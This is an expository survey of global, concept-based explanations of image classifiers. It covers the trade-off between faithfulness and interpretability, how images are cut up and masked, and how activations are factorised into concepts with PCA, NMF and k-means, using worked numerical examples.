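# Global explanations of image classifiers and the trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability

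## What a global explanation of an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "espresso" or "school bus". Nearly all of today's classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's answers fit a large set of labelled pictures, but nobody can tell by reading those numbers how the network will treat a given kind of picture. A global explanation describes how a classifier behaves over a whole class or dataset, for example what generally leads it to answer "espresso", whereas a local explanation accounts for one decision on one image.

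A global explanation has to describe the classifier accurately and be simple enough for a person to understand. Methods that meet one of these requirements well often meet the other poorly, and much of the research is about how to meet both well enough.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of classifiers, which explanation researchers still use as a test subject. A ResNet takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. It is a convolutional network, so it slides small grids of learned weights across the picture, and each grid responds to the same local pattern wherever the pattern occurs. Each layer repeats this operation on the output of the layer before. In the 50-layer version, the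 grid of positions shrinks from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7, while the numbers at each position increase from 3 to 2,048. The numbers that a network computes at an intermediate layer for a given image are called its activations.

The network then averages over the 49 remaining positions, which leaves 2,048 activations, and a last layer turns these into 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. These raw scores are the logits. The arithmetic is simple. For a class c,

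logit_c = w_c · a + b_c

where a is the list of activations, w_c a list of learned weights of the same length, and b_c a constant. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. If there were only two classes, with logits of 5 and 3, the probabilities would be about 88% and 12%. The label is the class with the highest score.

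*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and repeatedly mixes the numbers for each patch with those for every other patch, through an operation called self-attention. Much like a ResNet, it ends with one list of activations that represents the whole picture and a linear layer that converts the list into logits.

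One can therefore cut either kind of network in two. The encoder h maps an image x to activations, a = h(x). The head g maps activations to logits. The whole classifier is

f(x) = g(h(x)).

This notation follows Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*; some other papers swap the two letters. The network can be cut at any layer. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, cut it just before the last layer, reasoning that deep layers capture recognisable parts of objects while early ones respond to edges and textures.

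Engineers often build classifiers by linear probing, which *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) describes as freezing a large general-purpose encoder and training only a small head on labelled data. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy on ImageNet with this method. Explaining such a classifier mainly means finding out what the encoder's activations represent, because the head does little more than compute weighted sums of them.

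### One picture or a whole class

The most familiar local explanation is the saliency map, a heatmap showing which regions of a single image influenced the decision. Fel and colleagues describe its weakness as showing where the influential features are but not what they are. For example, a bright patch on the rim of a coffee cup doesn't show whether the foam, the colour or the curve of the china mattered.

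Fel and colleagues, by contrast, explained the espresso class in ImageNet. They grouped the images by the visual properties that most affected the classifier's decision and found five main strategies: bubbles and foam, latte art, transparent cups holding foam and black liquid, the handle of the cup, and, most commonly, the coffee in the cup. This is a claim about the class as a whole, and anyone can check it against espresso images not used to produce it.

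In the strictest sense, a global explanation covers every possible input. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) define it this way in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, and give as an example a plot of a classifier's decision boundary for data with only a few dimensions. They consider such an explanation practically impossible for high-dimensional data and complex models. This seems right for pictures made up of 150,528 numbers each. Researchers who offer global explanations of image classifiers describe general trends instead, often within one part of the data. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), for example, allows for global explanations of a subgroup.

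One way to explain a classifier globally is to explain its predictions on many individual pictures and pool the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a version of this in which a person judges the whole model from explanations of a small, varied set of predictions. The explanations come from LIME, a local method introduced in the same paper. LIME divides a picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random selections of patches and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a short weighted sum that predicts those outputs from the patches still visible, giving the most influence to copies close to the original. The resulting weights can be accurate for that picture but wrong for others. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that local fidelity "does not imply global fidelity", because a feature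 that matters across the dataset may not matter in a particular picture, and vice versa.

Averaging local explanations may not give an accurate global explanation, because opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose snow raises a classifier's score for "wolf" when the animal is grey and lowers it by the same amount when the animal is white. Each local explanation is correct about the effect of snow. But over equal numbers of grey and white animals, the average effect is zero, so the averaged explanation omits snow even though it influenced every decision.

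Explanations are harder to combine across images than across texts. The word "Posting" is the same in every document, so one can add up its importance over a collection, but a superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that combining image explanations would require some property that can be compared across images. They suggested colour histograms and left the problem to later work.

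They also found that people can sometimes combine individual explanations in their heads. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Then they showed graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME's. Of 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. But this classifier followed essentially one rule, and the ten pictures included a husky mistaken for a wolf and a wolf mistaken for a husky. A reader would be much less likely to recover the five espresso strategies from ten heatmaps.

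### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

The methods discussed so far are post-hoc, meaning they explain a classifier after training, without changing it. The alternative is to design a model to be interpretable from the start, which the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls "ante-hoc". For example, a concept bottleneck model first predicts properties such as "has wheels" and then computes the label from those properties alone. A part-prototype network compares regions of the image with stored examples of parts.

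Such designs do not guarantee a true explanation. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out that the encoder which produces the list of properties remains opaque, and they cite evidence that these models often give unfaithful explanations. A property labelled "has wheels" might respond to tarmac instead. Their own model restricts the kind of layer the network may contain, so that each logit is an exact sum of contributions from concepts, which are visual properties a person could recognise. In one of their examples, the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". This exactness holds only for the specially built model and does not help explain a conventional classifier already in service. According to *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), no earlier method had delivered concepts that were at once named, faithful and obtained without modifying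 the model.

### Faithfulness and interpretability

The idea of replacing a network with something readable that gives the same answers is older than modern image classifiers. In the 1990s, several groups worked on rule extraction, which tries to turn a trained network into if-then rules. The best-known result is Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, from the middle of that decade. Their definition of the task still applies: given a trained network and its training data, produce a description that people can understand and that classifies examples as the network does.

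Their algorithm, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests that ends in a label. Ordinary tree-building runs short of data in the lower branches because few training examples reach them. TREPAN generates new examples that satisfy all the tests above a given branch and labels them by running the network. It always extends the tree at the point where it estimates that agreement with the network can increase most. This estimate is the share of examples reaching that point multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.

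Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer. Trees with at most 15 internal tests had a fidelity of 94.1% for diagnosing heart disease, 85.7% for recognising promoters in DNA, 92.4% for finding protein-coding regions and 95.9% for congressional voting records. They limited the trees' size to keep them comprehensible, and noted that in some domains only a very large tree would match the network closely.

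Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the classifier does. Some papers call it fidelity or soundness, and researchers measure it in several competing ways. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model.

Interpretability is how well people can understand and use an explanation, and it depends on who those people are. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a machine-learning practitioner may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network, while a layperson would prefer a few weighted features. They also suggest that nobody can follow a sum with thousands of terms, even if each term can be inspected. Because understanding is hard to measure, researchers often measure an explanation's size instead. Craven and Shavlik, for example, counted the tests in a decision tree and the symbols in those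 tests. Such counts are convenient, but a short tree built on obscure features would score well and still be hard to understand.

An explanation can also match a classifier's answers without describing how the classifier reaches them. Suppose that, in a set of test pictures, rails appear in every picture of a train and in no others. The rule "if there are rails, answer train" would then agree on all of those pictures with a classifier that responds to carriages, but the two would disagree on a photograph of a carriage displayed off rails in a museum. Even if they agreed on every possible input, they could still compute their answers differently, just as one program can find seven times eight by repeated addition and another by looking it up in a table.

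In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. At each layer, the activations it implies should closely match those the model computes, over a stated range of data. TREPAN can achieve only behavioural faithfulness because it doesn't examine the network's internal computations. A method that rewrites one layer's activations as concepts can be checked for explanatory faithfulness at that layer by comparing the rewritten activations with the real ones, but it doesn't explain how the encoder computed them.

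Faithfulness and interpretability can conflict because a classifier computes with thousands of numbers, and an explanation short enough to read has to drop or merge most of them. People also find some concepts more natural than others, whether or not the classifier relies on them. When Bhusal and colleagues examined a network's decisions on rabbits, an earlier method ranked "head" as the most important concept, as a person might expect. Their own method, which was more faithful by their measures, ranked body fur first. Researchers disagree about whether the conflict is unavoidable.

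### Why pixels and single neurons are poor units

TREPAN's trees are readable because they test features that already mean something, such as a vote on a bill or a medical measurement. A tree grown the same way on photographs would test whether, for example, the blue value of pixel 31,407 exceeds some threshold. That pixel may fall on an ear in one picture and on grass in the next, so no statement about it can hold for a whole class. Bhusal and colleagues likewise object that scores for individual pixels reveal little about the body parts or visual cues behind an animal's classification. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) start *ConEx* with a similar observation, that many visual methods do not readily connect pixel importance with meaningful concepts.

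Larger patches help only partly. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". Because the tone covers the whole picture, a list of present and absent patches cannot express it.

Most current methods look inside the network for concepts in combinations of activations. A neuron is a single number in the list of activations, and the head computes each logit as a sum with one term per neuron, but these terms need not stand for anything a person would recognise. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explained that networks often encode a meaningful feature as a pattern across many neurons, and that each neuron may play a part in many features. Later work on image classifiers builds on the same idea. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues object to methods that equate one channel of a layer with one concept, and Ayonrinde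 and Jaburi compare the variables that matter in a network to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit and then discover.

### The steps of the task

Fel and colleagues showed that the main automatic methods all extract concepts from the activations and then score the importance of each. A usable global explanation needs more than these two steps.

1. **Choose the images and the pieces.** The analyst decides which pictures represent the class, and whether to run the classifier on whole pictures, crops or cut-out objects. Behaviour that these pictures never trigger cannot appear in the explanation.
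2. **Transform the activations.** The encoder turns each picture or piece into activations, and a second procedure rewrites these as a mixture of a smaller set of candidate concepts. The rewriting is usually approximate.
3. **Name and weight the concepts.** A person or another model puts words to each candidate, and the analyst estimates how much it moves the logit. A wrong name can spoil a concept that was otherwise sound.
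4. **Summarise.** Thousands of weighted lists, one per picture, become a few clusters, rules, example images or sentences. Rare cases tend to disappear here.
5. **Test.** One test compares the summary with the classifier. Another finds out whether people who read the summary understand the classifier better for it.
6. **Choose the level of detail.** Five concepts may be enough to notice that a classifier relies on snow, and far too few to certify one for medical use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one can interpret a network only at some chosen precision, and that the right precision depends on what the reader wants to do. The choice comes last because it needs the test results, and it often sends the analyst back to the second or fourth step.

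## Preparing the images: segments, crops, masks and labelled objects

A classifier's activations for a whole picture mix the contributions of everything in it, such as a bed, a wall and the light from a window. To find separate concepts, researchers usually cut each picture into pieces and run the classifier on the pieces. The way they cut the pictures affects the classifier's response and limits which concepts can appear in the explanation.

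Before cutting up any images, the analyst has to choose between those that people labelled "bedroom" and those that the model classifies as bedrooms. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses the model's predictions, so it would include a hotel lobby misclassified as a bedroom. The aim is to understand the model, not the people who labelled the data, and leaving out the model's mistakes could hide biases.

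### Four ways to cut up a bedroom

An example image is a photograph of a bedroom, 224 by 224 pixels. A bed with a striped cover stands against a plain wall, with a lamp on a small table beside it. The floor is wooden, and the evening light is dim.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced automated concept-based explanation (ACE) in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Like LIME, ACE cuts pictures into superpixels. It uses an algorithm called SLIC, which, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the picture, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its pixels. Nearness depends on both colour and position, so the superpixels are compact and fairly uniform. Ghorbani and colleagues ran SLIC with 15, 50 and 80 superpixels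 per picture to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures.

The bedroom image becomes 145 overlapping pieces. ACE fills the area around each piece with grey and stretches the result to the classifier's full input size, ignoring its proportions. The classifier might receive a lamp stand as wide as it is tall. It might also receive a few stripes from the bedcover enlarged about nine times, since one of 80 equal patches would be only about 25 pixels across.

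Superpixels are quick to compute at any scale and need no labels. Ghorbani and colleagues considered neural networks that segment pictures into meaningful objects, but these needed more computing and mostly could not work at several scales. However, a superpixel may straddle a pillow and a wall, or contain nothing recognisable. ACE deals with bad pieces by discarding them. It gets 7,250 pieces from 50 pictures, groups them into 25 clusters and keeps at most 40 per cluster, so it discards at least 86% of the pieces. Some of the discarded pieces are junk, but ACE does not measure how much useful information is lost with them.

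CRAFT instead takes random crops and enlarges them to full size. From the bedroom image, the classifier might receive a corner of the bed with part of the table and some floor. Crops leave no empty space to fill around an irregular outline, and Fel and colleagues point out that modern classifiers commonly train on crops anyway. But a crop seldom contains just one thing. If the classifier responds strongly to this one, the cause could be the bed, the table or both together, and CRAFT relies on a later step, factorising the activations of many crops, to separate them. Enlarging a crop also removes information about the original size of objects.

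*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) presents HU-MCD, a method that uses the Segment Anything Model to divide pictures into pieces meant to be recognisable to people. This network, described in *Segment Anything* (2023), takes a picture and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask marking the matching region. HU-MCD uses the finest available division of each picture and drops masks that cover less than 1% of it. In the bedroom picture, 1% is 502 pixels, so the bed, lamp, wall and floor would be kept, but an alarm clock 20 pixels across would be dropped.

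For the lamp, HU-MCD gives the classifier the picture at its original scale and the lamp's mask, and changes the network's calculations so that the rest of the room has almost no influence. The lamp keeps its place, size and proportions. Grobrügge and colleagues acknowledge that segmentation errors can still produce incoherent concepts, and their masking technique works only for convolutional networks.

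*Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) starts from pictures in which people have outlined and named the objects or their parts. To explain why a picture is classified as a bedroom, the method gives the classifier the whole picture with one or more objects sharp and everything else blurred. It restores one object at a time, then tries promising combinations, to find the smallest sets of objects that bring the score for "bedroom" to at least 95% of its original value. The bed alone might be enough, or it might take the bed and the wall.

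This method needs only the classifier's scores, not its activations, so an outsider could use it on a commercial system. Unlike LIME's superpixels, named objects recur across images, so the analyst can later combine the results into rules for the whole class. The main drawback is the labelling, although Vasu and colleagues suggest that newer segmentation models could supply the outlines automatically. The blur causes a less obvious problem, discussed below.

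### When the classifier responds to the cut

No training photograph shows a stretched lamp stand on a grey background. Such an image is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs statistically from the training images. If the classifier responds to it in an unusual way, the analyst can't tell whether the lamp or the grey background caused the response.

Blacking out parts of an image can greatly change a classifier's answer. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and classified the results with a ResNet-50. The model labelled a partly covered flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. Across many pictures with half their area blacked out, its answers shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle"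 and "carton". Covering a quarter of a picture was enough to make the answers largely unrelated to its content. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

The fill colour also affected explanations. When LIME was applied to the same ResNet with eight different fill colours, the regions it ranked highest agreed across colours little more than randomly chosen regions would have. This suggests that any method that paints over part of a picture can be checked easily by changing the colour and seeing whether the important concepts stay the same.

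The outline of a removed region can also mislead, because a black hole in the shape of sunglasses still suggests sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this by covering the labelled object in each picture and recording how often a ResNet-50 still classified the picture correctly. They then cut the mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which kept the covered area the same but destroyed the outline. For classes with distinctive shapes, such as sunglasses and obelisks, accuracy with black or grey fill depended noticeably on the intact outline. The fill colour also caused errors, and with the object blacked out, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse.

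In the bedroom, removing the bed might barely lower the score because a bed-shaped hole remains, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the bed was unimportant. Vasu and colleagues soften the edges of their masks for this reason. ACE does the reverse of these experiments, keeping one piece and greying out its surroundings. They therefore show what kind of error to expect from ACE, but not how large it is.

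### Grey, blur, inpainting and masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi also compared three ways of removing parts of a picture: painting them black, painting them ImageNet's average grey, and layer masking, their own technique for making a network ignore the removed parts. They removed pieces in random order and tracked the ResNet-50's accuracy as the removed share grew. Each number below is the area under the resulting accuracy curve, which amounts to the average accuracy across all levels of removal. Quickshift is another superpixel algorithm.

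| Treatment of removed pieces | 16 × 16 squares | SLIC superpixels | Quickshift superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.181 | 0.347 | 0.395 |
| Grey fill | 0.240 | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.542 | 0.551 |

All three treatments remove the same content, so the differences within a column come from what replaces it. Grey is somewhat better than black, and layer masking improves on grey by a larger margin. The gap is widest for squares, probably because scattered squares look most like a crossword.

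Other fills are meant to be less conspicuous. *IBO* (2024) describes one that draws replacement pixels at random from the picture's own range of brightness, which looks more realistic than black or blur but can still leave artefacts. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes estimating the missing pixels from the remaining ones and adding noise. In small photographs, a network trained to spot replaced pixels was much worse at spotting these than pixels of a fixed colour.

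**Blur** avoids hard-edged holes and preserves the picture's general layout, so it doesn't fully remove anything. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that a classifier that is robust to blur may seem not to need a region it relies on heavily. In Vasu and colleagues' explanation of the class "bedroom", the wall alone is sufficient for 4% of the pictures, but in some of these the classifier may also have been responding to a blurred bed in front of the wall. Their search never scores the fully blurred picture by itself. If that picture already passed the 95% threshold, almost any single object added to it would count as a sufficient explanation. They plan to replace blurring with a generative model to reduce unnatural inputs.

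**Inpainting** uses a generative model to fill the gap with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends it because blurred and blocked-out images are often unlike anything in the dataset. However, the most plausible content may be the thing that was removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which the model might paint back. Given a room with a lamp, a small table and a bed-sized gap, it might well paint another bed.

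Inpainting also works less well as the gap grows. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to change a picture towards the classifier's second-ranked class. It replaces between 10% and 50% of the picture, because the generator often just adds another object when more than half is replaced. To isolate the lamp in the bedroom, a generator would have to fill in well over half the picture. Inpainting is therefore better suited to removing one object than to showing one object alone.

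**Layer masking** changes the network's calculations instead of the picture. Alongside the activations, it passes a grid of ones and zeros through the network, with ones marking positions that belong to the kept piece. Before each convolution, it sets everything outside the piece to zero and then fills a narrow border with averages of neighbouring values, since a sudden drop to zero would look like an edge. After the convolution, it marks a position with a one if any part of its input came from the piece. The final average runs over marked positions only:

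a = (m₁a₁ + … + m₄₉a₄₉) / (m₁ + … + m₄₉)

where aᵢ is the list of activations at position i of the final 7 by 7 grid and mᵢ is that position's one or zero. With this technique, a ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70% on ImageNet when Balasubramanian and Feizi removed half of each picture in small squares.

Grobrügge and colleagues couldn't use the technique unchanged, because masks from Segment Anything follow an object's edge so closely that the averaged border would erase its shape. A tyre, for example, could turn into a uniform patch. HU-MCD therefore starts masking only after the first layer, whose 7-by-7-pixel windows take in a thin strip of the surroundings. For masks covering more than a quarter of the picture, which are often background, it trims the edge by the width of the window. In the bedroom, the lamp would keep its outline, while the wall would lose the strip where the bed's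 outline might show. They call this strategy pragmatic and admit that it isn't flawless.

The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) contains the most direct comparison for global explanations. It tests HU-MCD with masking, with grey fill at the original scale, and with grey fill on pieces cropped and stretched as in ACE. It measures how quickly accuracy changed as the most important concepts were removed from a picture or added back. Masking did best, and the two kinds of grey fill performed about equally. Their similar performance was surprising because a small piece at its original scale leaves the picture almost entirely grey, whereas a stretched piece leaves much less grey. Grobrügge and colleagues infer that distorting size and proportions is itself harmful. The comparison covers only ten classes and one network, and it was run by the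 people who designed the masking scheme.

A vision transformer can process an image without the patches that cover the unwanted region. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer largely kept its original predictions, or gave related ones, even when much of the image was left out this way. But the removed region can only follow patch boundaries, so the lamp would have a blocky outline.

Another option is to train the classifier on pictures with missing regions. This greatly reduced the bias in Jain and colleagues' ResNet, but an explanation of the retrained classifier may not apply to the original. Balasubramanian and Feizi also found that a ResNet-50 trained on images with grey patches handled grey well but still relied on the mask's outline for some classes.

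HU-MCD's predecessor, MCD, runs the whole picture through the network instead of cutting it up, and treats each position in a late layer's grid as a piece. The classifier then receives only ordinary photographs, but the pieces are coarse blocks that ignore the edges of objects. They also contain information from their surroundings, which is why *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) sets everything outside a segment to zero and runs the segment through the network by itself.

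The evidence favours layer masking for a convolutional classifier whose internals are available, and leaving out patches for a transformer. Someone who can only submit images and read the scores can do neither, and must use crops, blur, inpainting or a plain colour instead.

### How the pieces fix the vocabulary

An explanation can only include what the pieces can represent. Explanations built from labelled objects are the easiest to understand because every piece has a name, as in "bed and wall". But if the classifier recognises a bedroom partly by its dim evening light, there is no object with that label, so the search can only attribute the effect to the objects the light falls on. Similarly, if the classifier relies on the stripes of the bedcover, the explanation will only include the bed.

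Unlabelled objects cause a similar problem. In Vasu and colleagues' explanation, "wall and background" is sufficient for 7% of the bedroom pictures. If "background" covers everything the annotators left unlabelled, as the word suggests, this part of the explanation shows that something unlabelled mattered but doesn't identify it.

Segment Anything doesn't require a fixed list of names, but it still divides pictures mainly into things and their parts. *ConceptScope* (2025) criticises HU-MCD for missing textures, colours and subtypes of objects, and reports that HU-MCD typically finds concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky". ConceptScope uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations with a few concepts from a large dictionary, and finds "military aircraft" and states such as "landing". ConceptScope is a competing method, but the criticism is plausible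 because military and commercial aircraft have much the same outline.

ACE's smallest superpixels can capture colours and textures, and Ghorbani and colleagues found concepts such as blue and asphalt. Finer superpixels can also split what people would consider one concept. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three separate concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network represents them differently.

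Crops and superpixels can also reveal cues that few people would think to label. In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced this to two concepts, dirt and ski trousers. The trousers mattered because people often wear them to shovel snow. Similarly, ACE ranked players' jerseys above the ball for the class "basketball", and Ghorbani and colleagues then found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked.

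Pieces cut from an image poorly represent how its objects are arranged. If a classifier relies on a lamp being beside a bed, ACE will process the two separately, and CRAFT will capture the relation only in crops that happen to contain both. HU-MCD and Vasu and colleagues' method keep objects in their original positions, but their explanations list which objects matter without describing where they are relative to each other.

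Ghorbani and colleagues tested how much arrangement matters by placing examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, so the concepts were nearly enough without their usual arrangement. For more than half of the classes, it classified more than 40% correctly, compared with about 0.1% expected from guessing. The failures are harder to interpret because the blank background, and not only the random arrangement, could have caused them.

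## Turning a classifier's activations into concepts

The encoder turns each piece of a bedroom photograph into a row of numbers, called activations. With 7,250 pieces and a ResNet-50, these rows form a table with 2,048 columns and nearly 15 million activations. Concept extraction replaces this table with a short list of concepts and a score for how strongly each piece expresses each concept.

### One approximation, different constraints

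Call the table A. In their 2023 comparison, Fel and colleagues showed that the main extraction methods all look for two smaller tables, U and V, such that

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is a concept vector, a direction in activation space that represents a concept. Together, the columns form the concept dictionary. Each row of U contains the scores of one piece. With 25 concepts, U and V together contain about 232,000 numbers, less than 2% as many as A. The residual, R = A − UVᵀ, is the part of A that the product does not reproduce.

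Every method minimises the size of the residual, usually measured as the sum of its squared entries. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and V, which determine what a concept can be.

| Method | Constraint | Description of one piece |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | One score per row is 1 and the others are 0 | A copy of the nearest typical activation |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Concept vectors are at right angles | A sum over all concepts, with positive and negative scores |
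| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | No negative numbers in U or V | A sum of parts |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the scores, and few are above zero | A sum of a few concepts from a large dictionary |

ACE uses k-means, which groups the activations into clusters and takes each cluster's average, or centroid, as a concept vector. The reconstruction of each activation is its cluster's centroid, so the rest of the network always receives a typical activation. But k-means assigns each crop to exactly one concept, so a crop showing both a pillow and a lamp has to count as one or the other.

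PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. No other dictionary of the same size leaves a smaller squared residual. However, Fel and colleagues point out that PCA may miss an important concept that adds little variation, such as a dog's head when every picture of a dog shows it. PCA can also produce negative activations, which a ResNet's last layer never does because it ends in ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

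Requiring concept directions to be at right angles to each other can also split concepts unhelpfully. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022) gives examples in which PCA used two directions for a nose and, for the class "basketball", found no concept for the ball.

NMF can only add concepts together, so one concept can't cancel part of another, which tends to produce concepts that correspond to parts of things. Unlike k-means, it allows a piece of an image to express several concepts at once, and unlike PCA, it lets related concepts point in similar directions. CRAFT uses NMF, and so does the newer *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026), which extracts concepts from image patches and then trains a classifier on a graph of them.

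### From concept scores to the logit

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, showed how to connect the concepts to the classifier's output. They objected that ACE gives no way to go back from an explanation to the model and see how much information was lost. With their method, ICE, the analyst can multiply the scores by the concept vectors to reconstruct the activations, feed these to the head and compare the resulting prediction with the original.

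For a network that ends in averaging and a linear layer, the connection is exact. ICE splits the activations at each position i of the last grid into concepts and a residual:

aᵢ = Vuᵢ + rᵢ

The network then averages over the positions. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the averaged activations split in the same way, a = Vu + r. Substituting this into the formula for the logit of class c gives

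logit_c = w_c · a + b_c = u · (Vᵀw_c) + w_c · r + b_c

The first term is the concept scores times the concept weights. A concept's weight is the dot product of its concept vector and the class weights, v · w_c, so it is the same for every image. The second term is the residual's contribution to the logit.

This works cleanly only at the last layer. From any earlier layer, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so a slight increase in "stripes" might raise the logit in one picture and lower it in another. ICE can then only estimate a concept's average weight over many pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the last layer. Fel and colleagues later compared the blocks of a ResNet-50 on several measures of extraction quality, and the results also favoured the last block.

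To see how the choice of method affects the result, suppose a network has only three activations, and a picture produces (3, 2, 1). The class weights are (2, 1, −1) and the constant is zero, so the logit is 3×2 + 2×1 − 1×1 = 7.

Suppose NMF finds the concept vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The best-fitting scores are 3 and 1.5, which reconstruct the activation as (3, 1.5, 1.5). The first concept has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, so together they contribute 3×2 + 1.5×0 = 6 to the logit. The residual, (0, 0.5, −0.5), contributes the remaining 1.

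PCA could add a third direction, (0, 1, −1), at right angles to the other two. Its score of 0.5 multiplied by its weight of 2 gives the missing 1, which makes the explanation complete. But the direction is hard to name. If the second activation responded to stripes and the third to shine, a positive score would mean something like "more striped than shiny", and a negative score would mean the reverse.

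Suppose k-means has found the centroids (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2). The activation is closer to (2, 0, 0), so k-means replaces it with that centroid.

| Concepts | Reconstruction | Logit explained | Residual's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-negative concepts | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 1 |
| The same two and a signed direction | (3, 2, 1) | 7 | 0 |
| Nearest centroid | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 3 |

The concept (0, 1, 1) is clearly present in the picture but has no effect on the logit for this class, because the effects of its two nonzero components cancel out. A concept that helps reconstruct the activations may therefore be irrelevant to the decision.

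The length of the residual is also a poor guide to its effect on the logit. In the non-negative case, the residual is 19% as long as the activation and accounts for 14% of the logit. A residual of (0, 0.5, 0.5) would be just as long but would contribute nothing, since 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. An extraction method that minimises the residual's length doesn't use the class weights, so its concepts can represent details that don't affect the head's output.

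The concept contributions and the residual also add up to the logit for any dictionary, even a random one, because the residual contains whatever the concepts miss. An explanation that adds up to the logit is therefore informative only if the residual's share is small or the analyst reports that share.

### How the three older methods compare

Fel and colleagues ran PCA, NMF and k-means on the last layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. The results for ResNet-50 were:

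| Method | Relative error | Instability | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Relative error is the size of the residual compared with that of the activations. Fel and colleagues measured instability by repeating the extraction on different subsets of the data, pairing the most similar concepts from different runs and calculating how far apart the paired concepts' directions were. Lower values are better for both measures.

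The sparsity column appears to show the share of scores that are zero, although the text describes it as the share that are not. K-means allows only one non-zero score per picture, so its value of 0.95 makes sense only as the share of zeros, and implies a dictionary of 20 concepts. NMF would then use about 11 of the 20 for a typical picture, and PCA would use all 20.

PCA has the smallest error, as guaranteed mathematically, but its concepts change considerably with the data. NMF's error is only 0.03 higher, and its instability is less than half of PCA's. The order was the same on the other two networks for both measures. Fel and colleagues chose NMF as the best compromise, and Zhang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from tests of fidelity and experiments with people.

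However, even PCA leaves a residual more than half as long as the activations. Twenty concepts are easy to read, but they omit much of what the layer contains. The benchmark measures what is lost from the activations, so it doesn't show how much of the omitted content would have affected the logits.

### Concepts with more than one direction

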